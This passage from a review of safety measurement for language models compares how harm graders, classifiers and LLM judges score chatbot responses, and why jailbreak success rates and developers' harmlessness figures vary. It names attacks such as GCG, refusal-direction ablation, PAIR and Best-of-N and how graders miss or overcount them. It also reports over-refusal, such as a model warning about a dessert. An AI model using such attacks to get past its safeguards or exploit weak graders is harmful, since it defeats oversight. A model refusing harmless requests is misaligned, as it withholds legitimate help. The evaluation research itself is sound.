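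Meta reported high agreement among its raters, with an average Gwet's AC2 of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat. However, this statistic can be high even when raters rarely agree on which answers are violations. Suppose two raters each flag 4% of answers and give the same verdict on 95%. They would agree on a violation in only 1.5% of answers, and just one rater would flag another 5%. The simpler version of the statistic, AC1, would be 0.95, but Cohen's kappa would be only 0.35. Meta's agreement scores were lower for models with more violations.

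Meta also tracked safety with the reward model it used in training, and this score could rise without any reduction in harm. In one example, a user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. A version trained without safety data described a spicy Thai dish, which was wrong but harmless, and scored 0.53 for safety. The version trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan and scored 0.92. On 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, the share the model wrongly refused rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data. On ordinary prompts, the share wrongly refused stayed at or below about 0.05%.

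### Three graders for Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, provide a more direct comparison, because an AI judge and people compared the same models. The researchers, at Peking University, trained a chatbot with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The harm score comes from a cost model. It gives each answer a cost C, which should be above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. For each pair of answers, training minimises

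−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w·C_w) − log σ(s_l·C_l)

Here w is the answer that crowdworkers ranked as more harmful and l is the other one. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and σ converts a number into a probability. The first term trains the model to rank the two answers, and the other two train it to give harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The chatbot then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

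Dai and colleagues repeated this process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an open model. GPT-4 and human evaluators compared answers from the different versions. The table shows the final version's gain over Alpaca in Elo points and the share of comparisons with Alpaca it would be expected to win.

| Grader | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +268 (82%) | +245 (80%) |
| People | +238 (80%) | +364 (89%) |

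The two graders' harmlessness results match in direction and are close in size. Their helpfulness results differ more, with people reporting a considerably larger gain. Crowdworkers also labelled individual answers, and the share they labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The cost model showed the same trend. It scored Alpaca's answers as almost evenly split between harmful and harmless, and nearly all of the final version's answers as harmless. Dai and colleagues show these results as scatter plots instead of percentages. The version of the cost model they used for evaluation matched human safety labels 85.83% of the time on test data. If it made errors equally often on harmful and harmless answers, the crowdworkers' harm rates of 53.08% for Alpaca and 2.45% for the final version would become about 52% and 16%, and the measured reduction would be about 70% instead of 95%. Its actual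 error rates on the final chatbot may have been lower or higher, but a grader with this accuracy is poorly suited to measuring a harm rate of 2%.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that the Safe RLHF cost model too often scores safe answers as unsafe. It shows two answers labelled safe that that model scored as unsafe and the new model scored as safe. It blames the ranking term, which forces the model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. This explanation is incomplete, because both costs can still be below zero. Costs of −1 and −3, for instance, satisfy the ranking and both safety labels. Two examples chosen by a competitor are also weak evidence about the overall rate of false alarms.

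Human and GPT-4 judgments are a useful check on the cost model, but the human labels were not fully independent of it. Dai and colleagues used crowdworkers for both the training labels and the final safety labels, with the same 14 categories of harm in mind. In the training data, crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time, so although GPT-4 and people matched closely on average across many answers, they may often have disagreed about individual ones.

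### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's system cards use a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of answers that do not break the company's own policy. An automatic scorer, which OpenAI calls an "autograder" on its evaluations page, grades the answers. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it introduced Production Benchmarks, a new set of prompts based on difficult conversations from real use, because models had come close to the maximum score on its Standard evaluations. It had already used these benchmarks for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and used them again for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

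OpenAI built the new benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A score therefore does not estimate how often users encounter harmful answers. Selecting cases this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of requests, but on unrelated ones. If a developer tests both on requests that the old model failed, the old model may fail on nearly all of them and the new one on only 10%, although neither is safer overall. The effect is weaker when both models are newer than the benchmark.

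OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* notes that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. This avoids some of the problems that copying old scores caused in research using Perspective API. But the older models may have improved since launch, so the table shows the new model's gain over their latest versions, not over the original releases.

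The more recent claims are also comparisons. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and red teaming, with fewer unnecessary refusals. Both results matter because a model that refused everything would do well on safety alone. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. Tests for harmful content have the same limitation.

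Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, says that its internal safety results come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. It reports them as changes in percentage points relative to another model. Such changes are less sensitive to false alarms than percentage reductions, but they do not show how much harm remains. A one-point fall could be a drop from 2% to 1% or from 30% to 29%.

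Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses and revises its tests as models and threats change. Its February 2026 card included experimental, more difficult tests. In June, it updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect "evolving threat vectors". In July, it introduced a new set of conversations about elections for Claude Opus 5 and also ran the older Opus 4.8 on it. Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline answers. Because both models were tested on the new set, the change of test cannot explain the difference.

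Results are harder to compare when the categories change. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 97.84% of that model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. This was 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6, which means its failure rate was nearly three times as high, at about 2.2% against 0.8%. But Anthropic had also added a category for illegal drugs, split self-harm and eating disorders into separate categories, and merged two categories on child sexual exploitation. If the overall score is an average over categories, splitting one gives its topics more weight. The comparison is fair only if Anthropic also scored Opus 4.6 on the revised set.

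In *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's system card, the blogger thezvi complains that many measurements are incompatible with those in earlier cards because the methods changed. The review also welcomes more attention to how models behave in real use, where a harmful answer matters more than one only a determined attacker could get.

### The case for private graders

Developers have good reasons to write their own tests. A company needs to know whether its model follows the company's rules, and a general toxicity classifier cannot measure that. Policies differ, too. The blogger who reviewed the GPT-5.6 card does not object to gore when a user asks for it, while a grader built on a stricter policy would count such an answer as a failure. Private prompts are also less likely to end up in training data, and a model trained on its test prompts would look safer than it is.

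Dai and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it too slow and costly to be the only method, since developers need to test many versions of a model. A fixed automatic grader at least applies the same criteria to every version. When nearly every model gets a perfect score on an old test, developers who keep it for the sake of comparison can't see further progress or new failures.

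The drawback is that the same company writes the policy, trains the model to follow it and judges whether it does. A looser policy would lower the measured rate of harm even if the model stayed the same. Outsiders cannot rescore the answers if the developer keeps them private. Developers could address much of this without publishing dangerous prompts by rescoring old models with the current grader and reporting the grader's error rates for each model.

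### AILuminate as an outside benchmark

An outside benchmark can apply one definition of harm to models from different companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its safety benchmark in 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers then found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing these problems for version 1.0, named AILuminate. They found many more over the following months, and recorded even those they had no solution for.

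AILuminate has its own evaluator, so a company cannot improve its result by loosening its own policy. But a shared evaluator can still favour some models, as OpenAI's moderation classifier did when it flagged Llama-3's refusals. Users of the benchmark therefore need the evaluator's error rates for each model.

The benchmark is also less independent of the industry than an outside audit would be. The contributors to *AILuminate* (2025) include employees of Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind, which develop language models. These employees bring practical knowledge of how models fail, but their involvement also gives companies a say in the definition of harm that others may use to judge their products.

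## Eight evaluators applied to the same chatbot responses

Developers' harmlessness figures are hard to compare because the prompts, the models and the grader often change together. In their red-teaming study, Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving eight evaluators the same chatbot responses. The evaluators agreed on nearly nine responses in ten, and all of them rated one attack as far more successful than another. But they disagreed on most of the responses that a human annotator considered harmful, and two of them gave opposite results for which of two models was safer.

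### Where red-teaming studies get their definition of harm

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the scoring model, and 23 gave none. Some papers fall into more than one of these groups.

If a paper does not define harm, what counts as harm depends on its evaluator. The judge prompts in these papers ranged from one line asking for a harm rating between 1 and 5 to a rubric with 14 kinds of harm. A reader who sees a 5% success rate may therefore not know whether, in those cases, the model failed to refuse, wrote something offensive or gave usable instructions.

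### The experiment

Wan and colleagues used AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests and the dataset the reviewed papers reused most. They ran two attacks, GCG and refusal-direction ablation, on small versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 and collected 2,080 responses.

One evaluator was a list of 37 refusal phrases. Three were classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation classifier, and a classifier that the Center for AI Safety publishes for HarmBench, its red-teaming benchmark. The other four used judge prompts from the reviewed papers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave a score for two of the prompts and a yes-or-no verdict for the other two. One scoring prompt and one yes-or-no prompt included criteria for harm.

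The hand labels cover the 1,040 GCG responses. The first author assigned the labels without seeing the evaluators' verdicts and counted 48 successful attacks. The table compares the evaluators with these labels.

| Evaluator | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
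| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, score from 0 to 10, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
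| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses the annotator labelled as successes. That leaves only nine labelled successes among the responses they agreed on, so the annotator must have rejected at least one of the ten that every evaluator accepted.

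Much of the agreement was probably easy to reach, since all 918 rejected responses contained a phrase from the refusal list. Raw agreement is also a poor guide to an evaluator's quality. OpenAI's classifier agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses, but a program that called every response harmless would have agreed on 95%.

Depending on the evaluator, the success rate for the same 520 Llama-3 responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. An evaluator can also get the overall rate right while misjudging many individual responses. The judge that scored from 1 to 5 flagged 48 responses, the same number as the annotator, but 16 of the judge's flags were false alarms.

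Among the four GPT-4o prompts, those that asked for a yes-or-no verdict matched the human labels better than those that asked for a score. Prompts that stated criteria also matched better, but by a smaller margin. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the experiment cannot isolate either effect. For example, the prompt that asked for a score from 1 to 5 showed GPT-4o only the response, not the request that produced it.

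### How the cutoff changes the rate

Raising the 1-to-5 judge's cutoff from 3 to the maximum score, as some of the reviewed papers do, lowered its rate from 4.6% to 1.3% and its kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. At the higher cutoff, the judge flagged about 14 responses, so it must have missed at least 34 of the 48 labelled successes. A study that switched from the lower cutoff to the higher one between two measurements would report about 70% less harm, even if the model had not changed.

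The cutoff hardly mattered for the judge that scored from 0 to 10. The success rate based on its scores stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because most of them were close to 0 or 10. Researchers therefore need to know how a judge's scores are distributed before they can tell whether the cutoff matters.

A strict cutoff does not remove false alarms that receive the highest score. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for harm evaluators, includes replies that introduce a step-by-step guide but contain no steps. One LLM judge consistently gave these replies the maximum score of 5. Another gave them an average of 0.96 out of 1, although it was prompted to treat them as harmless.

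### Opposite conclusions about two models

OpenAI's moderation classifier rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable to GCG, although the human labels showed little difference. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama-3. Each of the other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

Testing eight evaluators raises the odds that at least one will show a difference by chance, so Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The difference under OpenAI's classifier remained statistically significant, but the one under the HarmBench classifier did not. A study that used only the HarmBench classifier would have had no reason to make this correction and could have reported that Llama-3 was significantly safer, with a p-value of 0.03.

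The published counts show how each gap arose.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by the human labels | 22 | 26 |
| HarmBench classifier: successes caught | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier: false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI moderation: successes caught | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation: false alarms | 11 | 34 |

The HarmBench classifier detected 77% of the successes on Llama-2 but 38% on Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Counting those 14 would raise the success rate it measured for Llama-3 from 1.9% to 4.6%, close to the 4.4% it measured for Llama-2.

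OpenAI's classifier caught few successes on either model. Without false alarms, it would have reported 1.3% for Llama-2 and 1.2% for Llama-3. The gap it reported between the models came entirely from false alarms, mostly on the refusals of bomb and weapon requests described earlier. Wan and colleagues gave the classifier only the response, so it could not take the request into account.

The HarmBench classifier missed 21 successes, while GPT-4o missed 9 when given the prompt that matched the human labels best. The prompt that the Center for AI Safety publishes for the classifier contains almost the same rules, word for word, so a narrower written definition does not fully explain the classifier's misses. Stating a criterion therefore does not guarantee that an evaluator will apply it as intended. The classifier is a fine-tuned Llama-2 model and received only the first 1,500 characters of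 each response, and either difference could have contributed to its misses.

Chouldechova and colleagues point to a larger reversal in published results for two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. The researchers treat the reversal as a sign of invalid measurement, but without human labels it is impossible to tell which judge ranked the models correctly.

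### The difference between the attacks

Under all eight evaluators, refusal-direction ablation succeeded far more often than GCG on both models. Its success rates ranged from 66% to 97%, while GCG's never exceeded 8%. None of the evaluator errors described above is large enough to close that gap.

The size of the gap between refusal-direction ablation and GCG still depended on the evaluator. On Llama-3, it was 58 percentage points under OpenAI's classifier and 91 points under the 0-to-10 judge. Ratios varied more because GCG's success rates were so low. On Llama-3, ablation succeeded about 9 times as often as GCG under OpenAI's classifier, but 47 times as often under the HarmBench classifier.

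These results do not measure how strong the attacks are in general. Wan and colleagues ran GCG with less computing power than its developers had used, which may have lowered its success rate. They also had no human labels for refusal-direction ablation, so they could not check the exact success rates for that attack. According to seven of the eight evaluators, ablation succeeded more often on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. Those seven included the HarmBench classifier, even though its scores for GCG had shown Llama-3 as the less vulnerable model.

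A large measured gap between attacks can also be wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on three models. An attack that used low-resource languages ranked first under refusal matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, but last under an LLM judge with a detailed rubric, at 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they read only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The evaluators agreed on which model was the most vulnerable overall.

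### Compliance and harmful consequence

Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators measure two different things, instruction compliance (whether the model did what the user asked) and harmful consequence (whether its output could cause harm).

Refusal matching is a crude test of compliance, since it counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as compliant. Llama Guard 3 classifies the text itself as safe or unsafe. The human labels were based on both compliance and harm, depending on the severity of the request. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if the model agreed and offered steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the response also had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count.

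Two responses illustrate this rule. One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce. The annotator labelled this a failure because the response did not carry out the request. Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's classifier flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody.

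Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard for consequence by breaking a response into steps and checking whether they are correct. Many responses that other evaluators had counted as successful attacks failed this check. The check suits a study of how much a model could help a criminal. Researchers studying whether safety training holds might still count a wrong answer as a successful attack, because the model attempted a task it should have refused.

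Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain toxic language without fulfilling a request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. Wan and colleagues ran into this problem with a ninth evaluator, a toxicity classifier that they left out of the comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses, none of them among the 48 labelled successes, most of which were harmful instructions in ordinary words.

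Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured compliance and toxicity on the same outputs. They trained two small models, Meta's Llama and one from Mistral, on ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often. For requests that sought hate speech, they also scored the toxicity of the non-refusals with Perspective API. Average toxicity rose with training for the Mistral model but changed much less for the Llama model. The Llama model's loss of safety would therefore look large in a study of refusals, but a study of toxicity might find little change.

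Individual answers differed even more. When a user asked for insults to use against a relative, the evaluator marked both models' replies as fulfilling the request. The Mistral model's reply was a list of insults and scored 0.899 for toxicity. The Llama model's reply was a gloomy remark about the economy and scored 0.040. It contained no insult, so the evaluator may have been wrong to count it. In another case, a model refused to insult Asian students and rebuked the user for asking. The refusal scored 0.548, which counts as toxic at the usual cutoff of 0.5.

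### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another called GCG. The study generated 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation and tested the one most likely to count as a success, but generated only one response per request for GCG. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

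Repeating a request can be about as effective as using an attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to Llama-2 50 times each without an attack, 83% of the requests got at least one response that was judged a success. An earlier study of 17 attacks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, reported 88% for the most successful attack on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent success could have come from the number of attempts.

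The requests can also undermine validity. Some of the 160 were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Even with an accurate judge, a high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

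The comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3 under GCG meets the first condition because both models answered the same 520 requests once each. It does not meet the second condition under the HarmBench and OpenAI classifiers, because those classifiers' error rates differed between the two models.

The evaluator for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the consortium behind AILuminate, makes many more errors. It misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so a model that never wrote anything hazardous would still have a measured hazard rate of about 38%. The benchmark's documentation warns against reading the rates as precise. The benchmark grades each system relative to a fixed reference, which removes errors that affect all systems equally, but the documentation acknowledges that errors may vary between systems and attacks.

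### One annotator and two old models

One person assigned all the human labels in the experiment by Wan and colleagues and also wrote the criterion after a pilot round. There were only 48 successes, so a few different decisions could change the results. An annotator who rejected the 14 misinformation responses that the HarmBench classifier missed would have counted 12 successes on Llama-3 instead of 26. That annotator might also have rejected some Llama-2 responses, but could still have agreed with the classifier that Llama-3 was safer.

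The labels also depended on what the annotator knew. Someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may miss a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit reference rather than the truth. They advise researchers to state their criterion, check the evaluator on a small labelled sample, and consider reporting more than one evaluator when comparing models or attacks.

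Llama-2 and Llama-3 date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may fail in other ways. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested six newer models on 400 HarmBench requests. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same responses using 12 prompts that shared a definition of harm but differed in structure and wording. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or framing moved that rate by up to 20 points. The rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2 points.

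DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. Models with similar rates were ranked less consistently. GLM-5 scored worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under most prompts but better under two. Zhang had no human labels to establish which prompt was the most accurate. Rates varied most across prompts for copyright requests, by nearly 40 points, while no prompt flagged any response to the harassment requests.

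## Human checks of the judges used in jailbreak research

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to respond to a request it would normally refuse. Papers that propose jailbreaks usually use an automatic judge to count successes, and some report success rates close to 100%. People who read the responses find nothing harmful in many of these counted successes. Stricter judges from 2024 and 2025 lowered the measured success rates and changed the ranking of some attacks and models. A 2026 audit found that four judges did little better than chance, but it tested them only on responses that one of the stricter judges had already flagged.

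### Jailbreaks that produced nothing useful

A 2023 paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-4 43% of the time. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) describe trying to reproduce that paper's main example, a request for instructions on making an explosive. GPT-4's answer began much like the published excerpt, but the rest was too vague to help anyone.

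The team went on to build StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with a judge that measures how useful a response would be to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, explain its rubric. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

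score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness would score (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. A response with no specific information that would help the user counts as a refusal and scores 0, even if it sounds willing to help. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate these scores, so researchers could run the judge on their own computers.

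To check the judge, five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses from four models, produced with 17 jailbreaks. They imagined being a malicious user and rated how much each response would help. The table compares several evaluators' scores with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluator | Average difference from people | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
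| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4, rating harm from 1 to 5 | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The rank correlation measures how closely an evaluator's ranking of the jailbreaks matches people's ranking, based on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Checking for refusal phrases gave a negative correlation, so the jailbreaks ranked as most successful by this method tended to be less useful according to people.

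Souly and colleagues found a likely reason. Jailbreaks that overcame a model's refusals also tended to make its answers worse. On harmless exam questions, one family of attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to below 15%. An evaluator that only checks for refusals gives these worse answers full credit.

According to Bowen and colleagues, many jailbreaks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on StrongREJECT. These scores are not directly comparable with the reported rates, because the requests and often the target models were different. A score of 0.2 could mean a little help in every answer or full help in one answer out of five, so it should not be read as a success rate of 20%. The human ratings are better evidence that older evaluators overstated success, because every evaluator scored the same responses.

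### Splitting a request into parts

A judge that gives one overall verdict can mistake a well-organised answer for a useful one. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, tried to prevent this by having a language model divide each request into at most five sub-questions, whose weights add up to 1. It then discards irrelevant sentences from the response, matches the rest to the sub-questions and scores the answer to each one from 0 to 1. A weighted total above 0.25 counts as a success, and 0.75 or more as a full success.

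In one example, a response to a weapons request listed baking ingredients, gave vague assembly steps and ignored the last part of the question. The three parts scored 0, 0.25 and 0, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The weighted total was 0.11, so the response counted as a failed attack.

Chu and colleagues had three people label each of 400 responses. The JADES evaluator matched the majority label on 98.5% of them, while no other evaluator they tested reached 89%. The small StrongREJECT model identified every successful jailbreak, but 17% of the responses it flagged as successful were failed attempts.

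Mu later tested the evaluators on the same 400 responses, using one open language model for all the judges that needed one. JADES was still the most accurate, at 92.3%, but its lead shrank from more than nine percentage points to less than three. StrongREJECT's rubric reached 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The choice of underlying model can matter a great deal. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for most of JADES's steps, the two versions agreed on only about 61% of verdicts, because GPT-4.1 often refused to grade the responses.

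Chu and colleagues then used JADES to reassess published attacks. The table shows the results for one of them, LAA, on 100 requests per model. The first column of results comes from the evaluator of JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark.

| Target model | JailbreakBench | JADES, full or partial success | JADES, full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90% | 49% | 6% |
| Vicuna | 89% | 57% | 8% |
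| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 10% |

LAA still worked at least partly on every model for about half of the requests or more. But GPT-4 went from the least vulnerable model to the most vulnerable, though the three-point gap between it and GPT-3.5 Turbo could be due to chance. Chu and colleagues suggest that stronger models give more complete answers once an attack gets past their safety training, so a stricter judge rejects fewer of their answers.

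The rates of full success are probably too low. In the test with human labels, JADES rated as partial successes 48 of the 117 responses that people considered fully successful.

StrongREJECT and JADES also give different impressions of an attack called PAIR. It was among the most effective attacks in the StrongREJECT tests, but JADES found that it fully succeeded on only 2% of requests to Vicuna and partially succeeded on 36%. According to Chu and colleagues, the responses PAIR produced often answered a slightly different question from the original. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both studies tested, JADES found 11% full and 43% partial successes. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different requests and StrongREJECT reports an average score instead of a success rate.

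### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports a larger human check. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They asked some directly and used four attacks for others. The small StrongREJECT model scored the responses, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5.

The labellers rated responses on a scale from 1 to 5, on which 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work. They rejected most of the flagged responses, even though this standard is looser than that of StrongREJECT or JADES.

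*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives two totals for its labels, 6,442 and 6,642. The second is correct, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers did another 4,272. It also matches the total in the conference abstract. Of these responses, 1,437 (22%) were labelled harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, but the paper swaps the two percentages.

The researchers used these labels to test four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They selected 2,746 responses so that, for every combination of model and attack, half were harmful and a judge that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger of two Gemma models.

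Choosing a different cutoff would not have helped much. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Mistakes by the hired labellers are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' decisions and agreed on whether the response was harmful in 95% of them. At that error rate, an accurate judge would still have scored far above 50%.

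### What the near-chance result covers

According to the paper's abstract, judges often degrade to "near random chance". StrongREJECT had already removed the easy cases from this sample, so the researchers measured accuracy only on the difficult ones. A judge that correctly clears 900 plain refusals and is right on 55 of 100 more difficult responses would be 95.5% accurate overall but 55% accurate on the difficult ones.

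The selection also puts any judge that resembles StrongREJECT at a disadvantage. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every response in the balanced sample and be right half the time, however accurate it was on responses outside the sample. The selection probably lowers the AUROC too, because it removes the clearly harmless responses, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

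Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT cleared, so the study cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. It can show the other judges' true-positive rates only on responses that StrongREJECT flagged, so it cannot establish how often judges in general overlook harm.

StrongREJECT's precision can vary widely between samples. In the test by Chu and colleagues, 83% of the responses flagged by the small StrongREJECT model were at least partly successful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people considered only 22% of the responses StrongREJECT flagged harmful. Part of the gap could come from a difference in how common harmful responses were in the two samples. If one response in 100 is harmful, a judge that catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 3.6% of the harmless ones has a precision of about 22%.

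Mu's results also suggest that difficult responses alone do not reduce judges' accuracy to chance. On 330 GPT-4o mini responses that included no refusals, JADES was 95.2% accurate and StrongREJECT was 93.0% accurate. Calling every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. No judge had selected these responses in advance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* better supports the conclusion that a second verdict from one of the other four judges adds little information once StrongREJECT has flagged a response.

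### Multiplying the success rate by precision

To remove false alarms from an attack's success rate, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the rate by the judge's precision:

corrected rate = measured rate × precision

If a judge counts 90% of attempts as successes but is right about only 20% of those (a precision of 20%), the corrected rate is 90% × 20% = 18%. Unlike the full error correction described at the start, this does not add back the successes that the judge missed. In the earlier example, the evaluator measured a true rate of 10% as 12.5%, with a precision of 64%. Multiplying 12.5% by 64% gives 8%, which is the true rate times the TPR of 0.8.

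Multiplying the measured rate by precision can still give the right percentage reduction. If the true rate falls from 10% to 2%, the same evaluator measures 6.5% with a precision of 25%, which gives a corrected rate of 1.6%. The corrected rate has then fallen from 8% to 1.6%, an 80% reduction that matches the true one. This works only if precision is measured separately for each system and the TPR stays the same.

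Precision matters most for attacks that generate many responses to each request. Such an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses, so false alarms accumulate, as they do over the 25 continuations in toxicity tests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack generated up to 10,000 responses per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would count the attack as successful on 63% of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

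In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the correction and the lowest afterwards, because the judge's precision differed so much between attacks.

However, the reversal depends on how many flagged responses the researchers consider. Multiplying by precision treats each successful request as if it had one flagged response. If five flagged responses each had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 67%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Best-of-N could still be effective for someone willing to read many responses, even though a single flag is weak evidence that the attack worked.

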